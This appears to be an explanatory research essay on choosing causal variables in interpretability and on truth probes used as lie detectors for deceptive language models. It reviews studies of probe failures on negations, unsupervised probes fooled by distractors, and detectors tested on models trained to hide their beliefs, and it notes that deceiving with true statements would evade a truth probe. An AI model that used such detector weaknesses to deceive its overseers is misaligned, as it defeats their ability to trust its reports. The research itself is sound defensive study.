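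How well each concept fits can also change with the conditions. If users add "give your best guess" to every prompt, the model might decline only 10 of the 100 unanswerable requests and still decline 95 of the harmful ones. The decline rate would then be 0.95 for "harmful" requests and 0.06 for all others, a wider gap than the one between 0.525 for "to be declined" requests and 0.02 for the rest.

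Stability of this kind is one of seven criteria that the philosopher James Woodward proposed in 2016 for choosing variables in causal explanations. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists them:

- It is clear what it would mean to intervene on the variable.
- Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables.
- One can change it independently of the others.
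- It satisfies the causal Markov condition, meaning roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, its remoter causes tell us nothing more about it.
- It allows relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible.
- Those relationships are stable when background conditions change.
- The resulting causal graph shows correctly what depends on what.

Total cholesterol fails the requirement of unambiguous effects because it is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 points of risk and each unit of HDL removes 1. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 units then adds 20 points of risk if the increase is all LDL, but removes 10 if it is all HDL. The forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* explains that studies of total cholesterol can contradict each other for this reason,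 and that using LDL and HDL as separate variables resolves the conflict. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* adds that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

"Harmful" has the same defect when treated as a cause of refusals. Making a harmful request harmless lowers the refusal rate to 0.02 if the new request is ordinary, but only to 0.90 if it is unanswerable. "To be declined" is better in this respect but less stable when users ask for guesses. Woodward's criteria can therefore favor different variables in the same case.

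### Truth, popular belief and likely text

If a language model represents statements as true or false, a monitor could flag statements that the model makes but represents as false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) calls this the lie detector approach. It depends on truth probes, which are trained to tell true statements from false ones.

"True" has close rivals, including "widely believed" and "likely to be written":

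| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | no | yes | yes |

Statements like the first two can't distinguish the three concepts. Negations separate truth from likely wording, but only statements like the last one separate truth from popular belief.

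Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested what truth probes do with negations. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann used the language model LLaMA 30B and first tested the probes on a topic they had left out of the training set. The probes did well until the test statements contained "not":

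| Test statements | Last layer | 4th from last | 8th from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, with the original facts and 550 negated claims about companies in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18%, because it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original statement. Probes trained without negations scored between 18% and 50%, so they did not just ignore "not", but they did not track truth either. When the training data included negations, scores rose above 50% but were still far below those for the original statements.

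Adding more negated statements to the training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would be enough. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be true, easy to check online and widely believed. They can't include "we are morally responsible for our choices", for example, because people dispute whether it is true.

### Probes trained without labels

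A method that needs no labels might avoid this restriction. Burns and colleagues proposed one, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The training minimizes this sum over all questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

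The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second rewards confident answers. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

But a probe that answers each question by coin toss can get a lower loss. If heads means p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and tails means the reverse, the loss is exactly 0 for every question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that any way of sorting the questions into two groups corresponds to a probe with the lowest possible loss. Which probe the training finds must therefore depend on something other than the loss, such as how prominent each feature is in the activations.

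The researchers demonstrated this with movie reviews and the language model Chinchilla. The probes were meant to detect whether a review was positive, and they did well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes detected that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

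In a further test, the prompts described Alice's general attitude without stating an opinion on each text. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them learned to predict what Alice would say about texts on companies.

The activations still contained information about the reviews. In plots, positive and negative reviews formed smaller groups within the groups for Alice's opinion. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the search method, but not against the idea that a model distinguishes true from false.

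Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result with plain statements and their negations. The loss was nearly 0, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for those with it, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues' method includes a normalization step to remove this difference, but it didn't work here.

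### Testing truth on new kinds of statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets that help separate truth from likely wording. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and added versions with "not", "and" and "or". For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. They also included text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. A probe that detects only likely wording should fail on some of these datasets.

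They suggest that a model may encode both truth and a rival such as "close association", which links Paris with France whatever the sentence says about them. Suppose an activation's first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and its second is 2 for closely associated things and −2 for others:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan. | (−1, −2) |
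| Paris is not in Japan. | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France. | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means between the first two statements is (2, 4). "Paris is not in Japan" has a dot product of 2 − 8 = −6 with this direction, so the probe classifies it as false. With all four statements, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly.

Training on a few negations wouldn't be enough to correct the direction in the toy example. In Levinstein and Herrmann's larger training set, the 550 negated claims were only about 3% of the statements. With that share, the toy direction would be roughly (2, 3.7) and would still get negations wrong. Their probes weren't linear, so this explains at most part of the low scores.

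In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models develop a more general representation of truth.

They also intervened on the activations. A prompt gave examples of statements marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with a new statement for the model to mark. Changing the activations along the fitted direction made the model treat false statements as true, and true statements as false. Directions computed from a difference in means influenced the output more than directions from standard linear classifiers.

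This is good evidence against "likely wording" and evidence that the model *uses* the direction when someone asks it to judge a statement. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it writes an ordinary paragraph. The data don't rule out "widely believed" either, because almost everyone who knows the subject agrees about simple, uncontroversial statements.

Later work continues the dispute over negation. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex real-world lies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, which would fit Marks and Tegmark's results for larger models. But its test counts a probe as successful if it ranks a true negated statement above a false one more than half the time, so a probe that did this 55% of the time would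 pass despite being useless as a lie detector.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why a model might encode truth. In the data they used to train a one-layer model, true statements tended to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. The researchers found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

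The same explanation could also support a rival concept. In real text, a popular misconception can appear among many true statements, so a model might do better by tracking which claims appear in otherwise reliable text than by tracking truth. The experiment shows how a truth direction can arise, but its data contained no such misconceptions.

### From truth probes to lie detectors

Researchers usually produce lies by telling a model to lie, which adds another difficulty. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared these prompted lies with lies from 13 models trained to hide what they believe. They tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more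 capable models.

On the models trained to lie, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The researchers attribute the judge's result partly to their method of verifying the hidden beliefs, which favored beliefs that appear in the written reasoning. The probes may have done worse because they had partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie, but other differences between the two groups of models could also explain the drop.

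*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector* notes that researchers often validate lie detectors on data closely related to the training data. A good detector must catch new kinds of lies, but it must also not flag honest text that is unusual in some other way. Even a perfect truth probe would miss a model that deceives people with carefully chosen true statements.

### Criteria for representing something

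In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding argues that a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, uses that information, and can misrepresent the property. Harding describes an ideal test for each requirement.

Showing that a model has information about a property requires a probe that predicts the property on new inputs. Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for all other properties almost unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the intervention removes information about grammatical number, the split should move toward 50–50. A change to 99% "was"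 and 1% "were" might also be an error, but it would have nothing to do with number.

If a model makes a mistake because it misrepresents its input, correcting the activations should fix the mistake. Suppose the language model BERT rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If we are right, changing the encoded part of speech to "noun" should make BERT rate the sentence as more acceptable.

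The requirement to leave other properties unchanged tests a concept against its rivals. To support "true", an intervention would have to make truth probes uncertain without affecting probes for "widely believed". Harding acknowledges that nobody can check every other property, so she suggests checking many of them, keeping the change to the activations small, and comparing its side effects with those of random changes.

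*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so they can't establish what a system represents in general. This is a problem if we want one list of a model's concepts. But to explain a particular behavior, we need to know the task, since "harmful" was the better concept for warnings and the worse one for refusals.

Freiesleben uses two similar conditions: part of a model must respond to instances of the concept, and changing that part must change the concept's role in the prediction. He also describes Boge's (2023) suggestion that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which serve the same function as a concept in some contexts but don't share its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, "widely believed" could be a proxy for "true".

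For truth in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a model can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
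- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it as one would rely on a belief when producing its output.

No single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate but failed on negations, and contrast-consistent search optimizes for a kind of coherence that coin tosses can satisfy. The directions for city statements and their negations differ, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. They expect that better methods may find a more complex encoding that is still uniform.

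Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for truth than for grammar, because beliefs can affect almost any output. In one example, a model must choose whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes it choose the newspaper, that suggests it uses the representation as a belief. This tests more than asking the model to print TRUE or FALSE.

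Coherence can exclude some rival concepts. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so "widely believed" could apply to each claim but not to their conjunction, which can't happen with "true". But coherence doesn't help with claims that nearly everyone accepts, and it can't exclude "what Alice believes" if Alice is consistent.

### More than one way to divide a system

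Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single right set of variables. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear systems in general and asks how far possible interventions or a preference for simplicity can help us choose between them.

For example, we can describe a stereo's settings by the left and right volumes, L and R, or by their sum T = L + R and difference D = L − R. Raising L by 2 while keeping R fixed raises both T and D by 2. Raising T by 2 while keeping D fixed raises both L and R by 1. T and D are convenient if the stereo has knobs for total volume and balance, while L and R are convenient if it has a knob for each speaker.

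Researchers can change any individual number in a neural network, or any combination of them, so the available interventions don't favor one description. Proportionality doesn't either, because it is a criterion for which distinctions to drop, and both descriptions of the stereo keep them all. Geiger and colleagues distinguish constructive abstractions, which merge states, from translations, which divide the same system differently.

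Rice is also cautious about claims to have found the right variables. Scientists have to choose from the variables that their data, measurements and mathematical methods allow, so they can usually claim only to have found the best of those available.

Woodward ties the choice of variables to a goal, however. Once we fix the goal, the system determines which variables serve it, so the choice isn't arbitrary. If later layers respond to T and ignore D, we can predict the output from T alone, but we need both L and R if we describe the system with those instead. Variables that fit old data equally well can also differ in how well they predict what happens under new conditions, and Geiger and colleagues regard such prediction as central to explanation.

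To distinguish "true" from "widely believed", researchers could test a probe on common misconceptions. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector* describes a detector that Zou and colleagues trained on plain facts and tested on TruthfulQA, whose false answers imitate human errors. If a probe's direction marks a misconception as false, that favors "true" over "widely believed". If it marks the misconception as true, the direction may track popular belief, or it may track the model's own beliefs and the model may be mistaken. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need misconceptions that the model avoids when it has to act on the facts. For example, the model might plan protection for a tower that lightning has already struck, despite the common belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice.
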